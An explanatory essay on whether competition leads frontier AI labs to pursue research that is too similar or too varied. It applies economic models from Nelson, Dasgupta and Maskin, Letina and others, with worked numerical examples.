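# Duplication and correlation of research strategies among competing AI labs

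## What it means for competing labs to run correlated research

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers, money and researchers, and they build their models by broadly the same method. Economists have studied rivals in this position since the 1950s, at first with weapons in mind, and their terms also apply to AI. The research portfolio is the set of approaches that all the competitors together are pursuing at one time. Correlation is the degree to which two labs' research succeeds or fails together. The social optimum is the portfolio that a planner would choose if they wanted a problem solved and didn't mind who solved it. The question is whether the labs' joint portfolio is too similar, too varied or about right compared with that optimum.

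### Why two teams may work on one problem

If two labs each have a 50% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, both fail 25% of the time, so at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If their attempts are perfectly correlated, the second lab succeeds exactly when the first does, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 50% and the second lab's spending adds nothing to it. Between these cases, the chance is 75% minus 25 percentage points times the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent attempts and 1 for perfectly correlated ones.

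The correlation coefficient can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that a basic research problem sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. If there are two candidates and two labs each try a different one, one lab is certain to succeed and the other to fail.

In their model, society needs a discovery only once. If two teams produce results of quality x₁ and x₂, society's payoff is max{x₁, x₂} minus the cost of both projects. The only benefit of a second project is therefore the added chance of a success, or of a better one, and that chance shrinks as the projects become more correlated. "Parallelism need not imply waste," they write, but they go on to argue that competition makes rivals' projects too similar.

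More variety is not always better, because an unusual method may have poor odds. If the first lab uses a method with a 50% chance of success, the second can either use it too or try something unrelated. When two attempts at the same method have a correlation of 0.8, at least one succeeds 55% of the time, so the unrelated method is the better choice if its chance exceeds 10%. When the correlation is only 0.2, at least one succeeds 70% of the time, and the unrelated method needs a 40% chance to match that. In that case, a second lab that chose an unrelated method with a 10% chance would make the portfolio too varied. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the correlation between labs that share a method and the odds of the alternatives, both of which are hard to measure.

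### Nelson's argument for parallel development

The economist Richard Nelson worked on this problem at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled how many competing projects to run in the early, cheap stages of a weapons programme. He published the better-known version in 1961, and Scherer (2011) retells and checks its worked example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

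The Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. With probability 0.6 they reveal a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and continue with a good one if there is one. The table gives the results under Nelson's assumptions. The figures for three parallel prototypes and for two perfectly correlated ones are calculated from the same assumptions.

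| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two independent prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three independent prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Two perfectly correlated prototypes at once | $100 million | 58 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

In Nelson's example, developing two independent prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad aircraft. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn independent and competing efforts as wasteful. But the result depends on the prototypes being independent. If they are always either both good or both bad, the second adds $10 million to the cost and saves no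 time.

Scherer's objection, in the last line of the table, is that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype and left out the option of trying designs one at a time, dropping each that tests badly. Trying designs in turn is the cheapest strategy but also the slowest, so the choice depends on how much society gains from having the result early. In Scherer's analysis, more approaches are worth funding when the benefits are large and when any single approach is likely to fail. Learning from finished projects favors running them in turn, while learning between teams as they work favors running projects in parallel.

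His most striking case is the atomic bomb. US authorities backed five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its plant in November 1942. A planner who had funded only one of the favourites could easily have picked the centrifuge.

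### Merton's multiples

Rivals also arrive at the same result without a planner. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently, whether at the same time or years apart. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists familiar examples such as Darwin and Wallace on natural selection, and Bell's and Gray's nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled almost 150 cases. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples.

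Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that when several scientists independently make the same discovery, it is a fallacy to conclude that all but one were superfluous. The historical record names the people who succeeded and mostly leaves out those who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many attempts it took to make the discovery likely. Reducing the number of attempts to improve efficiency may long delay a discovery that looked inevitable. A discovery can also go unnoticed until someone else makes it again. Repeated discoveries raise the chance that other scientists take up the finding and help to confirm it.

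Merton granted that duplicated effort may be wasteful on routine problems that anyone who works seriously on them will solve. He proposed an optimum amount of redundancy, at which the chance of a solution is close to its maximum and another attempt would add little. He admitted that he had barely formulated the problem of calculating that amount, let alone solved it.

Dasgupta and Maskin caution that multiple independent discoveries are to be expected whenever capable people pursue similar projects, so their existence does not show that the projects are too similar. That depends on whether there are too many such discoveries on average. Counting them also understates how much effort overlapped, because failed attempts leave few records. If two AI labs announce the same advance in the same month, that is evidence that their research is correlated, but it does not show whether a planner would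 have wanted less correlation.

### The recipe the labs share

How correlated the labs' research is depends partly on how they build their models. Their shared method is to pretrain large transformer models on text and other data, then train them by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a good, plain account of these stages.

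1. **The transformer.** A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, is one way of arranging such a network. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model give more weight to the parts of the input that matter most, for example the words that settle the meaning of a sentence.

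2. **Pretraining.** The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the product is a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular job.

3. **Scaling.** The developer repeats pretraining with a larger network, more data and more computing power. Over a wide range the prediction error falls along a regular curve, so a company can forecast roughly what its money will buy. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the research company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love this because it is a very low-risk way to invest.

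4. **Training on human feedback.** People judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of answer they prefer.

5. **Reasoning RL.** The model writes out long reasoning before it answers a problem in, say, mathematics or programming. A checker grades the answer, and the grade becomes the training signal for all the steps that led to it. Models trained this way also use more computing power each time they answer a question.

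According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages and from computing power applied when a model is used, and less from size alone.

OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini, Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, and the Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are all trained with some version of this recipe. How closely each follows it is hard to tell, because some companies disclose much less about their training than others.

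### Same problem, same approach, same experiment

People who complain that AI labs all do the same thing may mean that the labs work on the same problem, take the same approach to it, or repeat the same experiment. Two labs working on the same problem can have nearly independent chances of solving it. If they also take the same approach, their chances are more correlated, though not perfectly. Repeating an experiment comes closest to duplication, which is work that repeats what another lab has done or is doing and adds no new knowledge.

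Competition mathematics is an example of labs working on the same problem. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model both solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Having two attempts made it more likely that at least one would succeed. The second success was also somewhat useful as evidence that the ability did not depend on one company's model.

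Sutskever described OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as "ostensibly" products of the same method, in which the model is graded only after it reaches a solution. Patel cited an observation from DeepSeek's paper that there are so many possible paths of reasoning that a model may struggle to learn which unfinished ones are promising. Sutskever disagreed and expected that models could learn this. Published findings like DeepSeek's help other labs decide what to try, even labs that interpret them differently. The second lab to use the approach therefore added knowledge, and experts could still disagree about where to take it next.

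Strict repeats of a single experiment are harder to find in public. The nearest example is the transformer. According to Sutskever, no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. Patel observed, and Sutskever agreed, that everybody adopted the design only after people had validated it with more and more computing power. Each larger test checked again whether the design worked, which was useful because designs that work on a small scale can fail on a large one. Dasgupta and Maskin set this benefit aside, noting that independent confirmation of a discovery is "a different matter altogether" from making it a second time. A model that counts only the best result will therefore overstate the waste in repeated tests. The clearest duplication would be a routine test that a rival has already run but not disclosed, and whose result nobody would doubt.

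The transformer's history is also relevant to whether Nelson's argument applies to AI research. In 1959 he judged parallel development most clearly worthwhile when developers seek a large advance, when it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI research plausibly meets the first two conditions. Sutskever thinks it also meets the third, since proving an idea rarely takes the largest computers. Patel questioned how a lab with 50 ideas could tell the next transformer from a brittle one without testing at the scale of its larger rivals. If he is right, convincing prototypes in AI are expensive, and the optimal number of them is lower.

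### Why the answer matters

Correlated research could slow progress if the labs are all searching in one place. Sutskever said that in the years of scaling "everyone started to do the same thing", until there were more companies than ideas. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "homogeneity kills research". It argues that common tools and benchmarks give the dominant design momentum, so the field may settle on a method that is better than similar methods but not the best overall. This is an argument, not a measured result. A serious counterargument is that if the shared method is much better than the alternatives, a planner coordinating all the labs would concentrate on it too. The news outlet Transformer reports, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, that scaling still works so well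 that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop.

Overlap is expensive because the projects are large. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that research groups which rediscover the same innovations in parallel lower the return on everyone's investment. It adds that such groups seldom do exactly the same thing. Several may set AI agents to optimise the same type of program but use different prompts and strategies, so there is still something to gain from combining their results. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents an older economic model in which some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but competition can still produce more of it than society should want.

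Correlation matters for safety even when every lab succeeds. In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one flaw makes several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a design. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how this could happen in AI when companies adopt the same base models, training data or architectures, and a bias or vulnerability in one of them spreads to the products built on it. The risk is clearest when companies use the same component. Frontier labs mostly train their own models, so separate evidence is needed to show whether similar methods give those models the same flaws. If they do, a customer who keeps a second lab's model as a backup has less protection than they might expect.

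## The case that competition makes rivals' research too similar

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that rivals' research is too similar because each lab wants to be the one that succeeds, while a planner would not mind which lab did. A lab that tries a different approach gives society another chance of a solution. It also makes its rival more likely to be the only winner, which the lab has no reason to count as a benefit.

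### Two labs and two approaches

Suppose two labs are working on a problem. The prize for solving it is 100, which is also what the solution is worth to society. Approach A works with probability 0.5. Approach B works with probability 0.3, whether or not A works. Labs that use the same approach succeed or fail together. If both labs succeed, they split the prize.

| Choice of approach | First lab expects | Second lab expects | Chance of a solution |
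|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| First uses B, second uses A | 22.5 | 42.5 | 65% |
| Both use B | 15 | 15 | 30% |

If the first lab moves from A to B, it has a 15% chance of winning 100 because only B works, and a 15% chance of winning 50 because both approaches work. Its expected winnings are 22.5, which is 2.5 less than if it stayed, while its rival's rise by 17.5. Society's chance of seeing at least one lab succeed would rise by 15 percentage points, but neither lab moves because A is the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

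If B works with probability q, a lab that switches to it has an expected return of 75q, so it switches only if q is greater than one third. Society gains from the switch whenever q is above zero, because a second lab on A adds nothing to the first. The labs therefore leave untried every alternative whose chance of success is below one third, including some well worth trying.

If A works with probability p and B with probability q, a lab moves to B only if q exceeds p/(2 − p). When A is unlikely to work, B needs to be only about half as likely to work. When A is almost certain to work, B must be almost as good, but then society also loses little if nobody tries B. In this example the loss is never more than about 17 percentage points, and it is largest when A has a little under a 60% chance of working.

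All of this assumes that two labs working on A either both succeed or both fail. In the next table, A's chance of success stays at 0.5 while the correlation between the two labs' attempts varies.

| Correlation between two attempts at A | A lab moves if B's chance exceeds | Society gains if B's chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 40% |
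| 0 | 50% | 50% |

If the outcomes of labs using the same method have a correlation of 0.8, competition leaves a wide range of useful alternatives untried, but at 0.2 the labs choose nearly as a planner would. The argument is therefore persuasive for AI only if labs that share a method tend to fail together.

### The general model

Dasgupta and Maskin place research projects on a line from 0 to 1. One firm chooses a project a₁ from the upper half, and the other chooses a project a₂ from the lower half. The closer the projects are, the more correlated their results. The cost of a project, C(a), is lowest at the midpoint and rises faster and faster towards either end, because the model assumes that an unusual research strategy takes more materials and effort.

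The projects produce results of quality x₁ and x₂, and society's expected payoff is

E[max{x₁, x₂}] − C(a₁) − C(a₂).

The winner takes the full value of its result and the loser gets nothing. The first firm's expected payoff is therefore

E[x₁ if x₁ > x₂, otherwise 0] − C(a₁),

and the second firm's is the mirror image. The firms choose at the same time, each knowing the other's costs and benefits, and they settle where neither would gain by changing its project.

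The better result always belongs to one of the two firms, so their prizes add up to society's gross payoff. A firm would therefore make the same choice as a planner if it also counted the effect on its rival's expected prize. That effect is an externality because it falls on someone else and the firm ignores it. It follows, as Proposition 1 states, that competing firms stay too close together if moving further away would raise the rival's expected prize, and end up too far apart if moving away would lower that prize.

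In Proposition 2, Dasgupta and Maskin prove that when a firm moves its project away from a rival's, the rival's expected prize rises, and that competing firms therefore choose projects that are too highly correlated. The proof assumes two conditions. First, as projects move closer together, the chance of equal results must rise the most, and the chance of very unequal results must rise the least or fall. Second, the distribution of good and bad results must be symmetric.

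For example, suppose two firms compete and each firm's result is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. If the two results are almost identical, the better one averages 50, and each firm wins half the time and expects 25. If they are independent, the better one averages 66.7 and each firm expects 33.3. Society gains 16.7 from the difference, but a firm that pays to be different gets only half of that, so it will spend at most 8.3, while a planner would spend up to 16.7.

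For Proposition 3, Dasgupta and Maskin drop the assumptions that the winner captures the whole benefit to society and that firms are indifferent to risk. Projects now either succeed or fail, and all cost the same. An unusual project is less likely to succeed instead of costing more. A firm gets nothing if it fails, something if both succeed, and more if it succeeds alone. The firms still choose projects that are too highly correlated.

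The worked example above is close to this version. In the equations, the bias comes from what a firm earns when both firms succeed, because it is paid for a success that society would have had anyway. If a shared success earned the labs nothing, staying on A would be worth nothing and moving to B would be worth 15, so one of them would move.

### Too much spending and too much risk

The same model gives two related results. Proposition 4 is about projects that cost more and are expected to yield better or faster results. Because losing is expensive, each firm spends more on these projects than a planner would want, to improve its chance of winning. If one firm has already invested heavily and is likely to do very well, heavy investment by its rival adds little for society but may still benefit the rival a lot.

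Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a similar idea to AI. Three labs decide how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, while they compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. But Gan took the 18-month figure from an outside scenario and set the strength of the competition to match it, so the model shows that a race for a prize could explain such a speed but is not independent evidence that labs will reach it. The labs also choose only how fast to go, so the model covers spending but not how similar their research would be.

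In Proposition 5, Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that firms often take too much risk, assuming that very good results are not too rare. In their example, one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. Choosing the wider range raises its expected prize by about 0.28 and society's payoff by about 0.22, and the rival loses the difference of about 0.06. Society benefits from some extra risk because it uses only the better result. But the firm gains more than society does, so it would pay more for the extra risk than the risk is worth to society.

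Economists disagree about whether competition makes research too risky, and the answer depends on how they model the contest. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) found that in a winner-takes-all patent race with a symmetric distribution of invention times, competing firms' research is never safer than the social optimum and may be riskier. In *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, Cabral (1994) used a simple contest model and found that firms take too little risk.

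Firms can take too much risk and still choose research that is too similar. Risk is the spread of one firm's possible results, and it can be high whether or not that firm's results are correlated with a rival's. Two labs might each spend most of a year's budget on a very large training run with the same untested change. Each has taken a big risk, and the runs will probably either both work or both fail. Competition could encourage both because extra risk takes winnings from the rival and being different gives the rival winnings, so firms take too much risk and differ too little. Dasgupta and Maskin prove the result about risk for projects whose results are independent, so they do not derive the two biases together.

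They also do not conclude that competing firms spend too much on research overall. In the model, firms spend too much on being faster or bolder than each other and too little on being different, but the model does not show which effect is larger.

### The assumptions behind the result

Asked whether competition produces too many simultaneous discoveries on average, Dasgupta and Maskin write: "Our tentative conclusion is that there are". They are less guarded a few lines later, where they say that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" The tentative version is the one to keep, because the result rests on several assumptions:

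- Society gains only from the better result.
- The winner takes the whole prize, and in Proposition 2 the prize equals the full value to society.
- Projects that are close together are more highly correlated.
- An unusual project costs more or is less likely to work.
- There are two firms, and no others can enter.
- The firms are alike and choose once, at the same time, with full knowledge of each other's costs and benefits.
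- In Proposition 2, neither the firms nor society mind risk.

They also take the problem as given, so the model does not cover the separate worry that rivals crowd into the most attractive problems.

Dasgupta and Maskin's result depends on the fourth assumption, that being different costs something or reduces the odds of success. Otherwise, their firms would make their research as different as possible even without a planner. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that correlation as such matters to neither firms nor society. The assumption is plausible for AI, since a lab that leaves the shared recipe gives up tools and experience that already work. The larger that penalty is, the more likely labs are to pursue similar research, though a planner would also be more willing to let them.

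### What losing labs earn

The assumption that losers earn little fits AI labs worst. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The companies have counted revenue differently, and OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed source, but second place is clearly worth a great deal. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the same year that Anthropic overtook it.

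One reason is that customers buy from several labs. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that apps commonly use several models at once. In September 2026, 55.9% of businesses paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to figures from the finance company Ramp reported in the technology publication Big Technology. At least 28.5% must therefore have paid both, about half of those that paid for AI.

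OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue but are losing money. Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion and Anthropic's operating loss at $567 million. Investors still expect the second-place lab to be worth a lot. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) gives OpenAI a private-market valuation of $1.27 trillion, against $1.8 trillion for Anthropic after its first day of trading.

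These figures weaken the argument about similarity less than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both succeeded with similar methods, so their revenue shows what labs earn when they succeed together. In the worked example, the labs already split the prize in that case. Suppose they split it 63 to 37 instead, roughly as these two labs' revenue divides. A lab that is equally likely to come first or second still expects 50 from a shared success, so it still stays on A. The labs stay together because the reward for matching a rival's success is good. *Patentability Requirements and the Direction of Innovation* (Sandrini, 2025) finds something similar for patents. When the law protects innovations of little value, two competing firms tend to invest in overlapping technologies, and stricter requirements may lead them into different areas.

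The argument is weaker if a lab whose approach fails still earns something. Suppose that when one lab succeeds and the other fails, the loser gets L and the winner gets 100 − L. A lab then expects 22.5 + 0.2L from moving to B, so it moves if L is more than 12.5. AI labs could plausibly earn that much, because a lab whose method fails can adopt the one that worked and sell a similar model later. Dasgupta and Maskin rule out this later switch by having the firms choose only once.

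The evidence on rewards for losers is better in science, where Dasgupta and Maskin also thought the winner takes nearly everything. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races in which teams had independently worked out the structure of the same molecule, usually a protein, before either published. Coming second reduced a paper's citations by 21%, which left it with 44% of the two papers' combined total, compared with 0% if the winner took all.

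Both teams in these races had succeeded, so the 44% is again a reward for a shared success. It is stronger evidence against Proposition 4, because a team has less reason to overspend on winning when it gives up so little by losing. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were still working when a rival published. These teams took longer, but they often built on the winner's findings and turned to questions about what the protein does. Their position is closer to that of a lab whose approach has failed, which suggests that such a lab can recover something.

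People may still behave as if the winner takes all. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected a paper beaten to publication to get 59% fewer citations than the winning paper. Labs choose projects based on what they expect to happen, so if AI researchers are similarly pessimistic about the consequences of failing alone, they will choose more similar projects than the real rewards justify.

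Generous rewards for losers also create a different problem, because each lab would prefer the other to do the exploring. If the labs always shared the prize equally, each would gain 7.5 when one of them moved to B. A lab would therefore be willing to pay at most 7.5 in extra costs to move, while a planner would pay up to 15. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) studies this kind of free-riding over time and finds that researchers experiment less than a planner would want when losers gain enough from someone else's breakthrough. Paying losers thus makes labs more willing to try unusual approaches with poor odds, but they still spend too little on expensive ones.

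### When a second success is useful

In AI, a second good model gives customers a choice and brings down prices, which casts doubt on another assumption, that society gains nothing from a second success. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* describes how OpenAI intensified a price war in the summer of 2026 with a range of models that included cheaper ones. Among some 120,000 companies that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. The article quotes the chief executive of a sales startup who was moving work to OpenAI partly to save money and partly to depend less on any one supplier.

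The argument is weaker if a second success also has value to society. Suppose a second success adds v to society's payoff of 100 in the worked example. The chance that both labs succeed is 50% if both use A, but 15% if one uses B. Moving one lab to B is then good for society only if v is less than about 43. If a competing model is worth nearly half as much as the first, a planner might leave both labs on the same approach.

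A price war also reduces what the labs earn when both succeed. If each earned less than about 43 instead of 50, one of them would move to B voluntarily. This fits the finding in *The road not taken* that fiercer competition in the product market makes research portfolios more specialised.

Lower prices also have an opposite effect. Customers keep part of the value of the research, so even a lab that wins alone earns less than society gains. This makes no difference in the worked example, because a smaller prize reduces the return on both approaches in proportion. But it matters a good deal if an unusual approach costs more. In the earlier example with qualities from 0 to 100, a lab that captured only 40% of the value would spend at most 3.3 on being different, instead of 8.3, while a planner would still spend up to 16.7.

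### More than two labs

Adding a third lab to the worked example changes the result. If all three labs use A, each expects 16.7. A lab that switches to B expects 20, so one switches, and society gets the 65% chance of success. When more labs share the prize for A, each has less to lose by leaving. For a lab to gain by switching, B's chance of success must be more than one in three with two labs, one in four with three, and one in nine with eight.

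This encourages variety, but how much depends on how evenly the labs would share the prize. If two of the eight would take nearly all of it whenever A worked, those two would have almost as much reason to stay on A as in the original example. The other six would lose little by trying something else, if they could afford it.

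## The case that competition preserves variety

Competition can also lead labs to pursue different lines of research. A lab earns less when a rival has an equally good product than when it alone has something new, and fiercer competition widens the gap. In several economic models, this leads rivals to choose as much variety as a social planner would, and in some cases more.

### When being different costs nothing

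Bhattacharya and Mookherjee studied nearly the same contest a year before Dasgupta and Maskin. In their model, correlation itself doesn't matter to firms or society, but firms may still choose the wrong amount of risk. Whether they do depends on how much they dislike risk and on whether unusually early discoveries are rarer or more common than unusually late ones.

*Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) describes another result from the same 1986 article. When firms choose between two approaches to one problem, they make their research as different as possible, which is also the social optimum. The firms here avoid correlation, whereas in the earlier result they are indifferent to it, but in both cases they want what the planner wants.

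Dasgupta and Maskin agree, provided that a lab gives up nothing by being different. Suppose that in the original two-approach example B has the same 50% chance of success as A. A lab that moves from A to B then expects 37.5 instead of 25, and the chance of a solution rises from 50% to 75%. The lab ignores the 12.5 that its rival also gains, but its own gain is enough reason to move.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the alternatives compare with the favoured method. If several methods look about equally cheap and promising, competing labs should spread out across them without any help, and each additional lab can pursue another method.

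### What labs earn when both succeed

A price war can lead a lab to try B even when B is less promising. Suppose each lab's earnings from a joint success fall from 50 to 10, while a lab that succeeds alone still earns 100. If both labs use A, each now expects to earn only 5. A lab that switches to B, which has a 30% chance of success, expects to earn 16.5, so one of them switches.

More generally, if each lab earns s from a joint success, one lab moves to B when B's chance of success is above s/(100 + s).

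| Each lab earns if both succeed | A lab moves if B's chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50 | 33% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the last row, a lab earns money only when it succeeds and its rival fails, which is also the only time its success benefits society. The lab therefore gains as much from moving as society does, as long as a lone winner earns the full value of the solution and a second success is worth nothing to society. This holds for any number of labs and any correlation between their attempts.

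The algebra in Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 3 has the same pattern. Their expression for the bias contains the factor 1/(U − 1), where U is a firm's reward for succeeding alone divided by its reward for succeeding together with the other. The factor is 1 if joint success earns each firm half as much as lone success, and one ninth if it earns a tenth as much. It approaches zero as the reward for joint success approaches zero.

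The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this kind of competition in 1987. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) restates their result and tests how far it extends. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms sell identical products, compete on price and can each run several independent research projects. A successful project lowers production costs. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so an extra project pays only if every other project in the industry fails.

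Suppose each project costs 10 and has a 50% chance of success, and being the only successful firm is worth 100. The first project brings in 50 on average, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. The industry therefore runs three projects, whether it has two firms or ten. If AI labs competed like this, a merger that left at least two of them would not change the number of approaches they tried.

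Farrell and colleagues show that this no longer holds when competition is softer. In one of their examples, firms choose how much to produce, and several successful firms can all make a profit. The total number of projects rises until there are four firms and then falls. With more firms, more of them can profit from a success, but each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Expected welfare is highest with six firms. These numbers depend on the values chosen for the example, so they don't indicate the right number of AI labs, but the example does show that variety can be greatest with an intermediate number of firms.

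AI labs are probably between these cases. Where they fall depends on how much revenue a lab has left after paying to run its models but before paying for research, and revenue figures do not show that amount.

Very fierce competition can produce too much variety if society benefits from having two suppliers. If a second success is worth v to society, a planner moves one lab to B only if B's chance of success exceeds v/(100 + v), the same formula with v in place of s. Labs are therefore too similar when s, the amount each earns from a joint success, is greater than v, and too different when it is less. For example, if s is 10 and v is 30, a lab will move to B when B has a 15% chance of success, although society would be better off with both labs on A.

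### Letina's range of approaches

A model with only two approaches cannot show which ones rivals duplicate and which they leave untried. In *The road not taken* (2016), the economist Igor Letina lets firms choose from a range of approaches. Exactly one will work, all are equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. Each firm can pursue as many as it likes. Every firm that pursues the right one gets the innovation, and in the main version of the model, firms without it can no longer compete.

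The following example has two firms and ten approaches, which cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. With existing technology, each firm earns 25. A firm that innovates alone earns 100, and if both innovate, each earns 35.

If a firm pursues an approach that its rival has left alone, it has a 10% chance of earning 100 instead of 25, which is worth 7.5. If the rival has also chosen that approach, the firm has a 10% chance of earning 35 instead of nothing, which is worth 3.5. Both firms therefore pursue the three cheapest approaches, only one firm pursues each of the next four, and neither pursues the three most expensive.

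| | Both firms pursue | One firm pursues | Nobody pursues | Chance of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 1 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 70% |
| Two firms, fiercer competition | 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Merged firm | None | 1 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 40% |

In the second row, fiercer competition has cut each firm's earnings to 5 with existing technology and to 15 if both innovate. A lone innovator still has the market to itself and earns 100. An approach the rival isn't pursuing is now worth 9.5, because the firm has less to lose from replacing its current product. Copying the rival's approach is worth only 1.5. The firms drop most of their duplicate projects and take up more expensive approaches.

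In the last row, the firms have merged, and without a competitor they earn 55 from the existing technology. An innovation would add only 45, so the merged firm pursues an approach only if it costs less than 4.5. It also has no reason to pursue the same approach twice, so the merger reduces both variety and duplication. Letina proves that, in general, a merger reduces each or leaves it unchanged, although a merger that makes the firms more efficient may be an exception.

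He uses the model to explain why the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998. The merger would have reduced the number of suppliers of military aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The main concern was losing variety in approaches to innovation. Total research spending mattered less because the Department of Defense paid for most of it.

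Competition can still produce too little variety in this model. When one of the two original firms innovates alone, it gains 75 but ignores its rival's loss of 25 and any gain to customers from lower prices. If customers gain more than 25, the innovation is worth more to society than to the firm, and the firms leave some worthwhile approaches untried. Letina finds that firms always try too few approaches in a large class of models where they sell identical products and research lowers their costs. He concludes that any subsidies should go to expensive projects with high potential payoffs. Duplication may be too high or too low, because a second innovator adds to research costs but also lowers prices.

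Letina's model supports having several AI labs and making them compete hard. It assumes that all approaches are equally likely to succeed, so it fits best where the alternatives are as promising as the favourite but cost more to develop, and less well where labs avoid a method because they doubt it will work. AI labs' products are also not identical, so his result that the market explores too little may not carry over, although customers probably keep a good part of the benefit.

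### Variety as a way to block rivals

A firm may also pursue a second approach to keep a rival from succeeding with it. In another model by Farrell and colleagues, two paths lead to equally good innovations, and the firm that wins the patent on a path shuts the other firm out of it. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it is the only innovator and 30 if its rival succeeds on the other path. A firm that expects to win the patent on path A then earns 70 more by also winning path B than by letting its rival win it.

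The firm's success on B brings society no further cost reduction, because the innovation on A has already lowered costs. The firm may still divide its effort between the two paths even when concentrating on one would be more efficient, which leaves the portfolio with too much variety.

This is less likely in AI if labs protect their methods mainly by secrecy, which stops a rival from copying a method but not from discovering it independently. Farrell and colleagues describe another form of blocking that needs no patents. If research inputs are scarce, a firm can expand its work on a path to make those inputs more expensive for its rivals. AI labs compete for researchers, so a large lab could hire specialists in an unusual method partly to keep them from a competitor. The incentive is probably strongest when there are few labs, because a lab that blocks one of many rivals still faces the others.

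### How sharing credit spreads scientists out

Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about credit. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit for themselves can divide their work among approaches better than scientists who all back the theory most likely to be true. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's practice of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first also encourages a good division of labour.

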